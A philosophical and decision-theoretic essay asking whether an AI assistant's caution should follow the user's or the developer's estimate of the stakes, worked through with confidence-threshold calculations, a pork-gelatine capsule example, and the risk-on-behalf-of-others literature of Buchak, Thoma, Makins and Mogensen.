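# Whose Estimate of the Stakes Should Set an AI Assistant's Caution: the User's or the Developer's?

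## What caution is, and whose stakes could set its level

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks for people who write to it. Assistants make mistakes, and the developer (the company that trains and releases the assistant) must decide what the assistant does when it might make one. It can answer anyway, check first, add a warning, ask the user a question, or decline. Which of these is sensible depends partly on how bad the mistake would be, and the developer and the user sometimes disagree about that.

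Suppose a Muslim user has a new prescription and asks whether the capsule is free of pork gelatine. The assistant is 93% sure it is. The developer regards a wrong answer about an inactive ingredient as a nuisance, but the user regards swallowing pork as a sin. Should the assistant answer?

The 93% is illustrative, but people do ask this. A Muslim participant in *Recommendations for community pharmacy to improve access to medication advice* described having to check whether a medicine contains pork, alcohol or a gelatine capsule. Lababidi, Bobier and Rodger (2025), in *Animal-derived ingredients in medicines*, cite an audit that found gelatine in 20 of the 100 medicines most prescribed in British primary care. Manufacturers make gelatine from the skin or bones of pigs, cows or fish, and the National Health Service's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS) warns in *Avoiding animal contents within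 medicines* that companies sometimes cannot guarantee which animal it came from, because they buy from various suppliers and the source can change.

### Probability, cost, risk attitude and action

People who call an assistant too cautious, or not cautious enough, may be complaining about any of four things.

The probability of error here is 7%. It depends on the capsule and the assistant's evidence, not on the user's religion, so the user and developer have no reason to disagree about it. They may both have the wrong figure, though. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), language models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct, in which case the actual chance could be well below a reported 93%.

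The error cost, written L, is how bad a wrong answer is on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. It is one part of the stakes, which are how good or bad all the possible outcomes are, including the user getting no answer. The user and the developer estimate the stakes differently.

Risk attitude is the weight a person gives to worse outcomes beyond their probability and badness. Two users can agree that the chance of pork is 7% and that L is 4, yet want different things because one of them treats the 7% chance as if it were 25%. This is easy to mistake for a high estimate of how bad an error would be. A user may insist on 99% certainty either because they set L at 99 or because they set it at 4 and give a 1% chance of error the weight of a 20% chance.

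Caution is the action an assistant takes to avoid a particular error. Declining to answer (abstention) is only its bluntest form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) mentions hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. For the capsule, options also include looking up the product information or writing to the manufacturer.

### The confidence threshold

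The simplest version of the choice has two options, answering and abstaining. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, and let C be the cost of being left without one. Answering gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining is worth −C. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, which rearranges to

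p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. With C set to 0 for now, the developer's L of 4 gives a threshold of 4/5, or 0.80. A 93% chance of being right exceeds it, and answering has an expected value of 0.93 − 0.07 × 4 = +0.65. If the user's L is 99, the threshold is 0.99, and the same answer has an expected value of 0.93 − 0.07 × 99 = −6.00. The developer would then want the assistant to give the answer and the user would not, even if they agreed on every fact about the capsule.

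*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces the rule to Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers with a reject option. In Chow's version, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c, and the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8, equivalent to the developer's L of 4. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the rule in the instructions of tests for language models, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know", so that guessing raises the expected score only above confidence t. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that weights errors unequally, also penalizes needless refusals and arrives at the formula above. Its error penalties run from 0.07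 to about 105, with the median fixed at 2, so 4 and 99 both fall within its range, though 99 is close to the top.

Setting C at zero flatters abstention. Someone who gets no answer may skip a dose, or spend an afternoon on the telephone. A positive C lowers both thresholds, by very different amounts:

| Cost of abstaining (C) | Threshold if L = 4 | Threshold if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
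| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 6 | none: always answer | 0.93 |

The reduction is C/(1 + L), so a C of 2 lowers the developer's threshold by 40 percentage points and the user's by only two. The user's threshold would fall to 93% only if getting no answer were six times as bad as a correct answer is good. That could happen with a medicine the user badly needs. In *Barriers to Accessing Medicines among Syrian Asylum Seekers and Refugees*, participants with chronic diseases were in general no more willing than the others to take medicines containing alcohol or pork, but they were more willing when no alternative existed. The developer and the user may well disagree about C too, because a developer may assume that the user can always ask a pharmacist.

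With C at zero, the disagreement between user and developer affects whether the assistant should answer only when its confidence is between 0.80 and 0.99. Below that range both want it to abstain, and above it both want an answer. The assistant also doesn't need a precise value for the user's L. At 93% confidence, the break-even value is 0.93/0.07, or about 13.3, so the assistant needs to know only whether the user's L is above or below that. Acting on this information also looks technically feasible. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a single model trained to follow whatever confidence target the user writes in the prompt.

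Checking can remove the disagreement if it takes little time and effort. Suppose a check settles the matter for certain, but the time and effort it takes reduce the value of a correct answer from 1 to 1 − k. On the developer's stakes, checking beats answering at once (+0.65) when k is below 0.35. On the user's stakes, the best alternative is abstaining, worth 0, so checking is better for any k below 1. Both parties favour a quick look at a product database. They may disagree about something slower, like the search one pharmacist recalls in *Creating a culturally competent pharmacy profession*, which took "probably a couple of hours" and many calls to manufacturers to find a medicine in liquid form. Sometimes no check will settle the matter, since the manufacturer itself may not know.

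The assistant could also hedge. If it replies that the capsule is probably free of pork, that it is about 93% sure, and that the maker can confirm, the user can weigh that probability against how bad an error would be for them. I expect most people would find this the natural reply. However, it is only as reliable as the 93% estimate, and an overconfident figure would mislead exactly the user who cares most. Hedging is also unavailable when the assistant is acting instead of talking, such as when it chooses which brand to order.

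### Which error the caution guards against

In the capsule case, caution can be measured roughly on a single scale from less to more. A single scale doesn't work when the user and the developer fear different errors. Jehovah's Witnesses have long refused blood on religious grounds. In September 2026 the organisation announced, in *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, that its position on whole blood was unchanged but that members would decide for themselves about the main components. *Jehovah's Witnesses ease blood policy but maintain ban on whole-blood transfusions* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) lists these as plasma, platelets, and red and white cells. An assistant therefore cannot infer from membership alone what a user will accept.

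A Jehovah's Witness who still refuses red cells, as medical law in many countries allows, might ask an assistant for advice before an operation. The surgeon puts the risk of death without a transfusion at 10%. A developer who fears a death will think it safest for the assistant to urge the transfusion. To this user, the transfusion is the catastrophe, and following the advice would make it certain. The rule "take the more cautious of the two" doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because each party is being as cautious as possible about a different error. The rule could be changed to list the errors separately and use the larger estimate of each one's harm. But that requires a common scale for comparing a death with forbidden blood, and the user and developer disagree about that scale.

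The capsule example has a milder version of the same difficulty. The L of 99 represents the harm of calling a pork capsule pork-free, but a false alarm also does harm. Bokek-Cohen, Gonen and Tarabeih (2023), in *The muslim patient and medical treatments based on porcine ingredients*, mention reports of patients who stopped a medication after learning that it had porcine ingredients. An assistant that warns about pork on thin evidence could lead someone to give up a drug that was in fact acceptable.

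The user is not always more worried than the developer. SPS describes porcine gelatine in medicines as contentious among Muslims but acceptable to some. Bokek-Cohen and colleagues report that a 1995 conference in Kuwait ruled that gelatine becomes pure because the animal material is transformed, while a group of jurists hold that every part of the pig is impure except in life-threatening need. *Exploring Muslims' Health-Related Behaviours in Portugal* (Omar, Dramce and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 100 worshippers at Lisbon's central mosque, 62 of whom said they did not take gelatine-based products. The convenience sample was young and well educated, but it is enough to show that knowing a user is Muslim does not determine L. For a user who follows the Kuwait ruling and is merely curious, L might be 0.5, which gives a threshold of one third. If the assistant were only 70% sure, that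 user would want the answer (+0.55), but the assistant would withhold it under the developer's L of 4 (−0.50), so adopting the user's stakes would make the assistant less cautious.

### Four candidate answers

The assistant could set its caution by the user's stakes. The user swallows the capsule, and the harm that Lababidi and colleagues describe, distress at having unknowingly violated a deep conviction, exists only because of that person's values. Those values are difficult to find out, but judging by the break-even calculation, a rough idea will often be enough.

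The assistant could use the developer's estimate of the stakes. A developer can decide in advance how heavily to weigh an error, test the assistant against that standard and answer for the result. But the same estimate has to serve many different users. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but call this impractical for tests because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the group of users. A general rule can also leave out the harm a user has in mind. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament that manufacturers have no legal duty to declare animal-derived ingredients on a medicine's label, because such a statement "does not convey warnings on the safety of the medicine". That is a reasonable account of the label's purpose, but it gives almost no weight to the Muslim user's error. *The unseen animal behind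 medicine* argues instead for prominent labels, because they could reduce inadvertent consumption.

A third possibility is the assistant's own estimate of how bad the error would be. Lei and colleagues had several language models rank errors by severity and compared their rankings with those of 25 graduate students; the correlation was 0.71. The models' pooled judgment is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to what people in general consider serious. However, the models were rating errors for "an ordinary adult", and the stakes for the user with the capsule may differ.

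The assistant could also combine the two estimates, but its decision can then depend on how it combines them. Averaging the two values of L, the penalty for an error, gives 51.5 and a threshold of about 0.98, so the assistant should not answer at 93% confidence. Averaging the two thresholds gives 0.895, so it should answer. Alternatively, the developer could set limits and the user's stakes could set the level of caution within them.

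Philosophical argument can test which of these answers fits defensible principles about risk and respect for persons. Religious rules for cases of doubt and the law of medicine and finance record how people with long experience of the conflict have handled it. Surveys can measure how much the consequences of an error differ from person to person, and experiments can show whether models act on a user's stakes when given information about them. Developers' written rules, together with studies of use, show which answer companies have chosen and how it works in practice.

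## Taking risks on someone else's behalf

Decision theorists have studied a narrower version of this dispute, in which two people agree on how likely and how good or bad each outcome is but differ in risk attitude, and one has to choose for the other. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reviews what philosophers have said about whose risk attitude should guide the choice. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* raises the same question about AI agents.

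Thoma gives the example of a patient with a life-threatening condition who values every remaining year of life equally. With treatment 1, the patient is certain to lose 2 years. With treatment 2, the patient has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and a 90% chance of losing none. Treatment 2 is slightly better on average, with an expected loss of 1.8 years, but a patient might well choose treatment 1 to rule out losing 18. Neither choice looks irrational to Thoma.

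### Why both treatments can be a rational choice

On the usual reading of expected utility theory, the patient who picks treatment 1 is making a mistake. If each year is worth the same, the best option is the one with the lowest average loss. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. With two possible outcomes,

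REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where u is how much the person values an outcome and p is the probability of the better one. The risk function r turns that probability into a weight. It has to give 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it can't fall as p rises. With more outcomes, the formula gains one term for each step up the ranking. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

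In Buchak's example, a person who avoids risk weights probabilities by r(p) = p². Treatment 2 has a 90% chance of 0 and otherwise gives −18, so this person scores it at −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42 and chooses treatment 1, which scores −2. A risk-neutral person scores treatment 2 at −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8 and prefers it. Choosing treatment 1 doesn't require as much risk aversion as squaring gives, only a weight on the 90% chance below 16/18, or about 0.89.

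Buchak defends such people by arguing that values and probabilities don't settle how to combine several possible outcomes into a single score. Taking the average is one way, and Buchak sees no special reason to privilege it. But Buchak would still call some attitudes unreasonable, such as that of a person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident, though that person may be perfectly consistent. Mogensen (2022) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak puts the limit of reasonable risk aversion near caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, which makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6.

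### Permissive, required and deferential answers

Thoma distinguishes three views about which risk attitude a doctor should use when choosing for the patient, if more than one is acceptable. The permissive view is that the doctor may use any rational attitude, including the doctor's own. The required view is that morality requires one attitude for all such choices, perhaps risk neutrality or strong risk aversion. The deferential view is that the doctor should use the patient's attitude, or a best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

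Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. Doctors already accept that a patient's values determine how good or bad a health outcome is, and Makins thinks the reasons for this, autonomy and beneficence, apply equally to risk. A doctor who has to choose for a patient respects the patient's autonomy by approximating the choice the patient would make, which depends partly on the patient's risk attitude. Deference also serves beneficence. Either satisfying people's preferences makes their lives go better, or their preferences are good evidence of what would, and people have preferences about the risks they run as well as about the results.

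The argument is weaker if a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing one's ends. Suppose the doctor gives treatment 2 to a patient who would have chosen treatment 1, and the patient loses no years. The patient has still missed out on something if people value safety for its own sake. But Buchak holds that a risk attitude only governs how someone pursues what they want, and on that view the patient got everything they wanted. Thoma compares a risk attitude of this kind to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Picking the right-hand one for that shopper would not insult them. But Thoma also allows that a risk attitude may be a trait central to someone's identity, or a resolution about how to live, and overriding that would be more serious.

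Makins thinks doctors should defer only to the risk attitudes that patients endorse on reflection. Some people always play safe and wish they didn't, and some habitual gamblers would rather be careful. Makins thinks a doctor would be wrong to copy either attitude. People can have such desires about their risk attitudes whatever kind of attitude those are. This refinement deals with the counterexamples, but the person choosing now has to work out which attitudes the other person would endorse, which is a lot to learn from the single message an assistant may have, even if a doctor may have known the patient for years.

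In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, Bovens (2014) thinks it reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves, even if their willingness to gamble is fully rational and well informed. People who gamble with their own welfare and lose can take responsibility for the loss. Good people find it harder to dismiss a loss they have caused someone else, and may refuse to let it happen "on my watch". Bovens claims only that the extra caution is permissible, not obligatory.

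Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, applies this to childbirth. In the example, a vaginal birth has a two-thirds chance of the best outcome, worth 1, and a one-third chance of the worst, worth 0, while a caesarean guarantees an outcome worth slightly less than 2/3. A fully informed mother who goes by the average would decline the caesarean, but an obstetrician might perform it anyway. Bovens cites a study by Johnson and Rehavi in which mothers who were not doctors had more unscheduled caesareans than mothers who were. On Bovens's charitable interpretation, obstetricians follow a colleague's wishes but make cautious decisions on behalf of other mothers. Bovens acknowledges that the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that money explains much of it.

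Thoma has a good objection to the argument from responsibility. If the decision-maker's distress is what counts, the choice is no longer purely for the other person's sake. If the distress instead shows that the decision-maker may choose the risk attitude, it is unclear why they may choose only extra caution. They might equally say that they could not bear to deny a patient the only chance of a decent life.

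According to Buchak, when you know what risks a person would take, you should choose as they would. When you don't, you should use the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. For example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave moderate pain in one case and mild pain in the other. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either for yourself but should choose ice for the acquaintance, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

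The reason is what you could say to the acquaintance afterwards. If you apply heat and the muscle turns out to be pulled, "it might have been a spasm" is a poor reply to someone in intense pain. If you apply ice and it turns out to be a spasm, you can say that heat might have caused agony. And if you knew that the acquaintance thought the gamble worthwhile, you can defend taking it however it turns out. Thoma complains that Buchak doesn't explain the asymmetry between too much caution and too little. That seems slightly harsh, since these imagined conversations are an attempt to explain it, but they rely on the same intuition as the shoulder case. Thoma also reports Hecht's counterargument that gambling for a person can be permissible when only the gamble could lift them to a minimally decent life.

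Buchak's default favours the less risky option, meaning the one with the milder worst case. For an assistant, that is not always declining to answer. Declining is less risky only if having no answer is less bad than getting a wrong one, which may not be true for someone who needs the medicine tonight.

Buchak has since tried to bring known and unknown attitudes to risk under one principle. In a conference talk in July, Buchak (2026) connected taking a risk for another person to distributing benefits and burdens across people. An earlier form of the idea treats a patient's possible futures as if they were different people and gives the worst-off future the strongest claim. Thoma had asked why that claim should lapse once we learn that the patient likes taking risks, and a principle that covers both cases would have to answer this. The comparison with distribution is also disputed. *Avoiding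 risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) rejects Buchak's assumption that parties to a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

### One choice, many people

Deference becomes harder to defend when a single choice affects several people. In an example from Mogensen, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each scores the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the flip would raise their total welfare from 10 to 11 whichever way the coin lands, so anyone who defers to both of them has to accept a total that is certain to be lower.

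It is tempting to reply that 5 and 5 is better than 11 and 0 because it is fairer. In the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) blocks this reply with a lottery of 100 tickets:

| Option and person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: Afryea | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| F: Afryea | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5M | $0 |

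Whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay out the same two prizes, so neither option is fairer or yields a larger total. Yet both people may prefer F, and such preferences are common. Afryea would take a certain million over a gamble that might pay nothing. Beom-seok will probably win nothing either way, and would accept a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning in exchange for a much bigger prize. Mogensen concludes that a moral view concerned only with how good outcomes are can't explain why we should choose F. The reason has to come from respect for the two people, each of whom wants F.

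Blessenohl generalised this kind of conflict into a dilemma. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it, we must sometimes choose between an act that everyone likes less than some alternative and an act that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative. The article proposes resolving the dilemma by considering the complaints each person could make about a choice.

The dilemma applies even to an assistant that talks to one user at a time, because the developer writes one rule for all users. Suppose a million patients face Thoma's choice, their risks are independent, and all of them want treatment 1. If they all get it, they lose two million years of life in total. With treatment 2 they would lose about 1.8 million, and with so many patients the total would almost always be within 20,000 years of that figure. A developer who looks at totals sees 200,000 years saved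 at almost no risk, but each patient given treatment 2 still faces a 10% chance of losing 18 years. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis that discusses therapeutic AI, Zhou (2026) would go by the totals only when the patients' attitudes to risk are unknown and the decision comes up often. When the attitudes are known, Zhou defers to them.

Mogensen finds that Buchak's default is also limited when a choice affects who will exist. A person who is never born has no level of welfare, so nobody can work out how that person would evaluate the gamble. This is a serious problem for applying the default to climate policy, but it doesn't arise for an assistant's user, who already exists.

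### When the parties disagree about the outcomes

All of this assumes that the person choosing values the outcomes as the person affected does. Thoma says so explicitly, and suggests that a decision-maker might adopt the patient's valuations because they believe they have to defer to them or because they believe the valuations are correct. The developer in the capsule case has accepted no duty to defer and doesn't share the user's view of pork. Buchak still makes the assumption in recent work. According to the abstract for Buchak's July 2026 talk at the Australian National University, published on RSSS's *Jack Smart Lecture* page, choosing for others when the results are certain would require only knowing what is best for them. The user and the developer disagree about what that is.

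Under Buchak's formula, answering beats abstaining when r(p) is at least L/(1 + L), if going without an answer does no harm. The table gives the resulting confidence thresholds for three risk attitudes, to show how much the assumption matters. The last row extends Buchak's rough limit, r(0.5) = 1/6, to other probabilities by treating r, for convenience, as a power of p. A differently shaped curve would give somewhat different figures.

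| Risk attitude | Threshold if L = 4 | Threshold if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | 0.894 | 0.995 |
| Near the limit of the reasonable, r(p) = p^2.58 | 0.917 | 0.996 |

The assistant's 93% confidence is above every threshold in the middle column and below every threshold in the right-hand one, so whether it answers depends only on the estimate of the stakes. A developer could adopt the table's most cautious attitude on the user's behalf, keep its own L of 4, and still have the assistant answer. The choice of risk attitude would matter if the assistant were, say, 85% sure.

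The case for deference is stronger here than it was for risk. Makins starts from deference about outcomes and extends it to risk, and Thoma notes that anyone who rejects it for outcomes is unlikely to accept it for risk. The worry about lettuces doesn't apply either, since avoiding pork is one of the user's ends and not a habit of choosing between means. There is less in the literature to defend the starting point against someone who disputes it, and Makins calls it fairly uncontroversial. The autonomy argument doesn't require the user to be right about pork, but the version of the beneficence argument that treats preferences as evidence does require users to be good judges of their own interests, which a developer could deny. Denying it would be odd when the question is what a person's own religion requires of them, and more plausible if the user believed that gelatine was poisonous.

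If the assistant defers to the user on both stakes and risk, it can also act on the user's demand for 99% certainty without knowing whether it comes from a high L or a strong aversion to risk. If it should defer only on stakes, it has to tell the two apart. Buchak's limit helps a little. On the curve in the table's last row, a person with a reasonable risk attitude would insist on 99% only if their L were at least about 38, well above 13.3, the break-even value at 93% confidence.

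Bovens's permission does little to support the developer's position. It allows a decision-maker to add caution, but in the capsule case the developer wants less caution than the user does. Bovens also adds the caution to the affected person's own valuation of the outcomes, so the argument already uses the user's stakes. If the parties rank the outcomes differently, as they do over a blood transfusion, they also disagree about which choice is more cautious.

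The best support for the developer in this literature comes from a reply by Pettigrew, which Mogensen reports. It suggests that the people affected by a choice are entitled to a say in the risk function, because many risk functions are equally reasonable and picking one needs a justification those people can accept. They are not necessarily entitled to a say in the values of the outcomes, because the correct moral theory may settle those. On this view, the user could decide how heavily to weigh the 7% chance of pork but not how bad eating pork would be. Mogensen finds it implausible that a compelling ideal of respect would stop there. The capsule case supports this objection, because the user would have a say only in the risk weighting, which makes no difference to the answer. Pettigrew's premise also requires a moral theory that determines how bad it is for a Muslim to swallow gelatine,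 and a developer's view that it is a nuisance is not such a theory.

Buchak's default changes most when the user's stakes are unknown, rather than their risk attitude. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and don't know whether they prefer chocolate or vanilla, Buchak says there is no rule about which to assume. You may choose arbitrarily, follow your own taste, or go with what most people like. By this reasoning, an assistant that knows nothing about a user could fall back on the developer's estimate. But the wrong flavour does little harm. A user who avoids pork but ate some because of the assistant's answer could ask why it answered, and "most people wouldn't mind" seems a weak reply.

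An alternative to following the majority is to weight the minority by how much they stand to lose. Suppose some of the people who ask about gelatine set L at 99, the rest set it at 4, and the two scales are comparable. At 93% confidence, answering does more harm than good on average once the first group exceeds about 10% of those asking. Most people who take medicine may not object to gelatine, but those who ask whether a capsule contains pork are probably not typical.

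## Whether an assistant acts for its user or its developer

A doctor who picks a treatment is choosing for the patient, but it is less obvious whom an AI assistant is choosing for. The user asks the question, but the developer decided in advance how the assistant would handle such questions, for this user and everyone else. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

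The argument concerns artificial agents that make decisions but can't bear moral responsibility for them, such as self-driving cars, trading programs and nursing robots. Such an agent is a moral proxy, meaning it decides on behalf of a human party. That party could be what Thoma calls a low-level agent, a person such as the user who would otherwise have faced the choice. Or it could be a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who determines how a large number of machines will choose.

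Much of the writing on machine ethics assumes that a machine acts for its user. From 2016 to 2020, MIT's Moral Machine website asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. In a 2021 article for the London School of Economics, Thoma points out that the project treated each crash as one driver's decision, although the designer is choosing a policy for every car.

### One rescue and a hundred rescues

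In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral centre that counts all lives equally would always choose it. Many human coordinators would go to the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the chance of saving three were only 34%, going to the second would still save slightly more lives on average, 1.02, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one.

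Suppose a designer has to settle 100 of these choices at once, with the same rule for all of them and independent outcomes. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the second rule saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (it is about 0.04%), so insisting on the safe option now looks unreasonable.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A human driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such incidents, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is roughly 0.7%.

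The designer and the coordinator can share an attitude to risk, make no mistakes, and still want different things, because the coordinator faces one rescue and the designer faces all 100. If both square probabilities in Buchak's formula, they score a single trip to the second accident, with its 0.5 chance of saving three lives, at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives. For one rescue, they therefore prefer saving one life for certain. For all 100 rescues as a package, they score the risky policy at about 141 lives and the safe one at 100, so they prefer the risky policy.

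The designer needs more repetitions when the risky option is only slightly better. With the 34% chance, the risky policy would save fewer people than the safe one in about 46% of runs of 100 rescues, and each run would need about 33,000 rescues for that figure to fall below 0.5%. A regional rescue service won't carry out that many, though a widely used assistant may well face a common question that often.

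The outcomes also have to be independent, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that errors become perfectly correlated when many institutions use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that the same work showed a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare. If the 100 rescues succeeded or failed together, the risky policy would have a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which is the original gamble on a larger scale. Errors about the capsule could be correlated too. If the manufacturer switches from fish to pork gelatine and the assistant relies on an old data sheet, everyone who asks about that capsule gets the same wrong answer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*,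 Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think people have exaggerated the dangers of relying on one algorithm, but they mainly discuss hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed however firms rank the applicants, whereas the number of wrong answers about a capsule can vary.

Users can sometimes judge a risk over many repetitions themselves. Thoma adds in a note that people who face a risk very often may have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100, which would lose them money overall only about 7% of the time. Someone who lets an assistant book restaurants every week is in a similar position. Users and designers conflict most over choices that are rare and serious for each user but common across all users.

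### The case for each side

Thoma finds one argument for the user promising. It rests on liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and companies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. They can stay neutral by letting people decide matters within their own sphere, for example by giving a machine adjustable ethics and risk settings. This works less well for cars, because one driver's setting affects others. If drivers are free to choose selfish settings, they may all end up worse off, and they could all have reason to accept a compulsory setting. Neutrality supports the user more strongly in the capsule case, because the answer mainly affects the person who swallows it. The user is also the person at risk, unlike the rescue coordinator, who isn't one of the victims.

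Thoma also points out that users feel responsible for what the machine does. They decide to use it, their own lives may be at stake, and they often see the harm happen and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a choice is a considerable burden if they neither controlled it nor know that someone tried to make it reflect their considered judgement.

The designer's perspective gives better aggregate results, and designers do control thousands of choices. If they acted purely as each user's proxy, they would have to disregard totals they can foresee. Thoma adds an argument about luck from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Two people may use the same model of car in the same way, but only one of the cars encounters a stumbling pedestrian. Blaming that car's owner alone seems unfair. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spread the responsibility over all the users, but one could also assign it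 to the company.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest responsibility for dealing with its risks and users "moderate" responsibility at most. The survey's definition of responsibility combined obligation with capability and causal influence, so the ratings partly reflect how much power developers have. Douglas et al. (2025) argue in *Ethical Risk for AI* that whoever makes decisions about an AI is ethically responsible for the risks those decisions impose. They add that people who can't make such decisions depend on those who can, and risk being dominated by them. A developer's control therefore gives it duties to users, but that doesn't mean the developer's values should decide what counts as harm to users.

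Thoma argues that saying the assistant acts for both parties, because both are responsible for what it does, doesn't remove the conflict between them. If designers build in the users' caution, more people will almost certainly die overall, and it seems unfair to blame the designers for that. If they build in risk neutrality, some rescues will save nobody when the team could have saved one person for certain, and it seems unfair to blame users for a choice they would not have endorsed. Users did choose to use the machine, but Thoma thinks they can reasonably resist blame for a rule that makes sense only across many cases. Anyone who will be responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their own perspective, and the designer can't satisfy both claims. Thoma doesn't think negotiation avoids the problem, because the parties would first have to agree whether they were negotiating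 over one choice or many.

That last step seems too quick. A user and a developer could each judge a proposed rule from their own position and accept one that neither likes best. Thoma also allows that one person can be responsible for a choice framed from another's perspective. A designer could build a machine around the designer's best estimate of users' values, give users no control over the machine, and remain mostly responsible for what it does. People could then hold the designer accountable for how well it estimated those values, rather than for the total number of deaths.

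Thoma (2021) says that the right choice between the user's perspective and the designer's isn't obvious and may vary with the context. Taking the user's perspective leads to aggregate results that are almost certainly worse, but taking the designer's gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

### A thousand answers about gelatine

In both of Thoma's examples, everyone agrees on how to count the outcomes because each life has the same value, but in the capsule case they don't. If 1,000 users ask about pork gelatine, the assistant is 93% sure each time, and the errors are independent, it will give about 930 right answers and 70 wrong ones.

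| Scale | Value of one answer | Expected total for 1,000 | Range containing about 95% of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's (L = 4) | +0.65 | +650 | +570 to +730 |
| Users' (L = 99) | −6.00 | −6,000 | −7,600 to −4,400 |

Repetition makes the developer almost certain that answering does good overall, and the users almost certain that it does harm, but repetition doesn't help them decide which scale to use.

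The argument from totals may favour the users' scale. Thoma requires the designer to make the same choice in every case, but an assistant can treat people differently if it knows what matters to them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users set L at 99 and the other 900 set it at 4. If the two scales are comparable, answering everyone gives 900 × 0.65 − 100 × 6 = −15, answering nobody gives 0, and answering only the 900 gives +585. A developer who cared only about totals, and counted each loss as the user does, would therefore want the assistant to go by each user's stakes. The developer could refuse to count losses that way, on the ground that swallowing gelatine isn't really so bad, but it would then be relying on its own view about pork, and having many users is no evidence for that view.

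A dispute about risk attitude is different, because if the coordinators all want to save one person for certain, doing what each of them wants still leaves fewer survivors.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán wrote the Rethink Priorities report on risk and AI agents, with funding from OpenAI. In their example, an assistant that plans dinners needs information on whether its user prefers a 50% chance of a table at a fashionable restaurant or a booking at a mediocre one.

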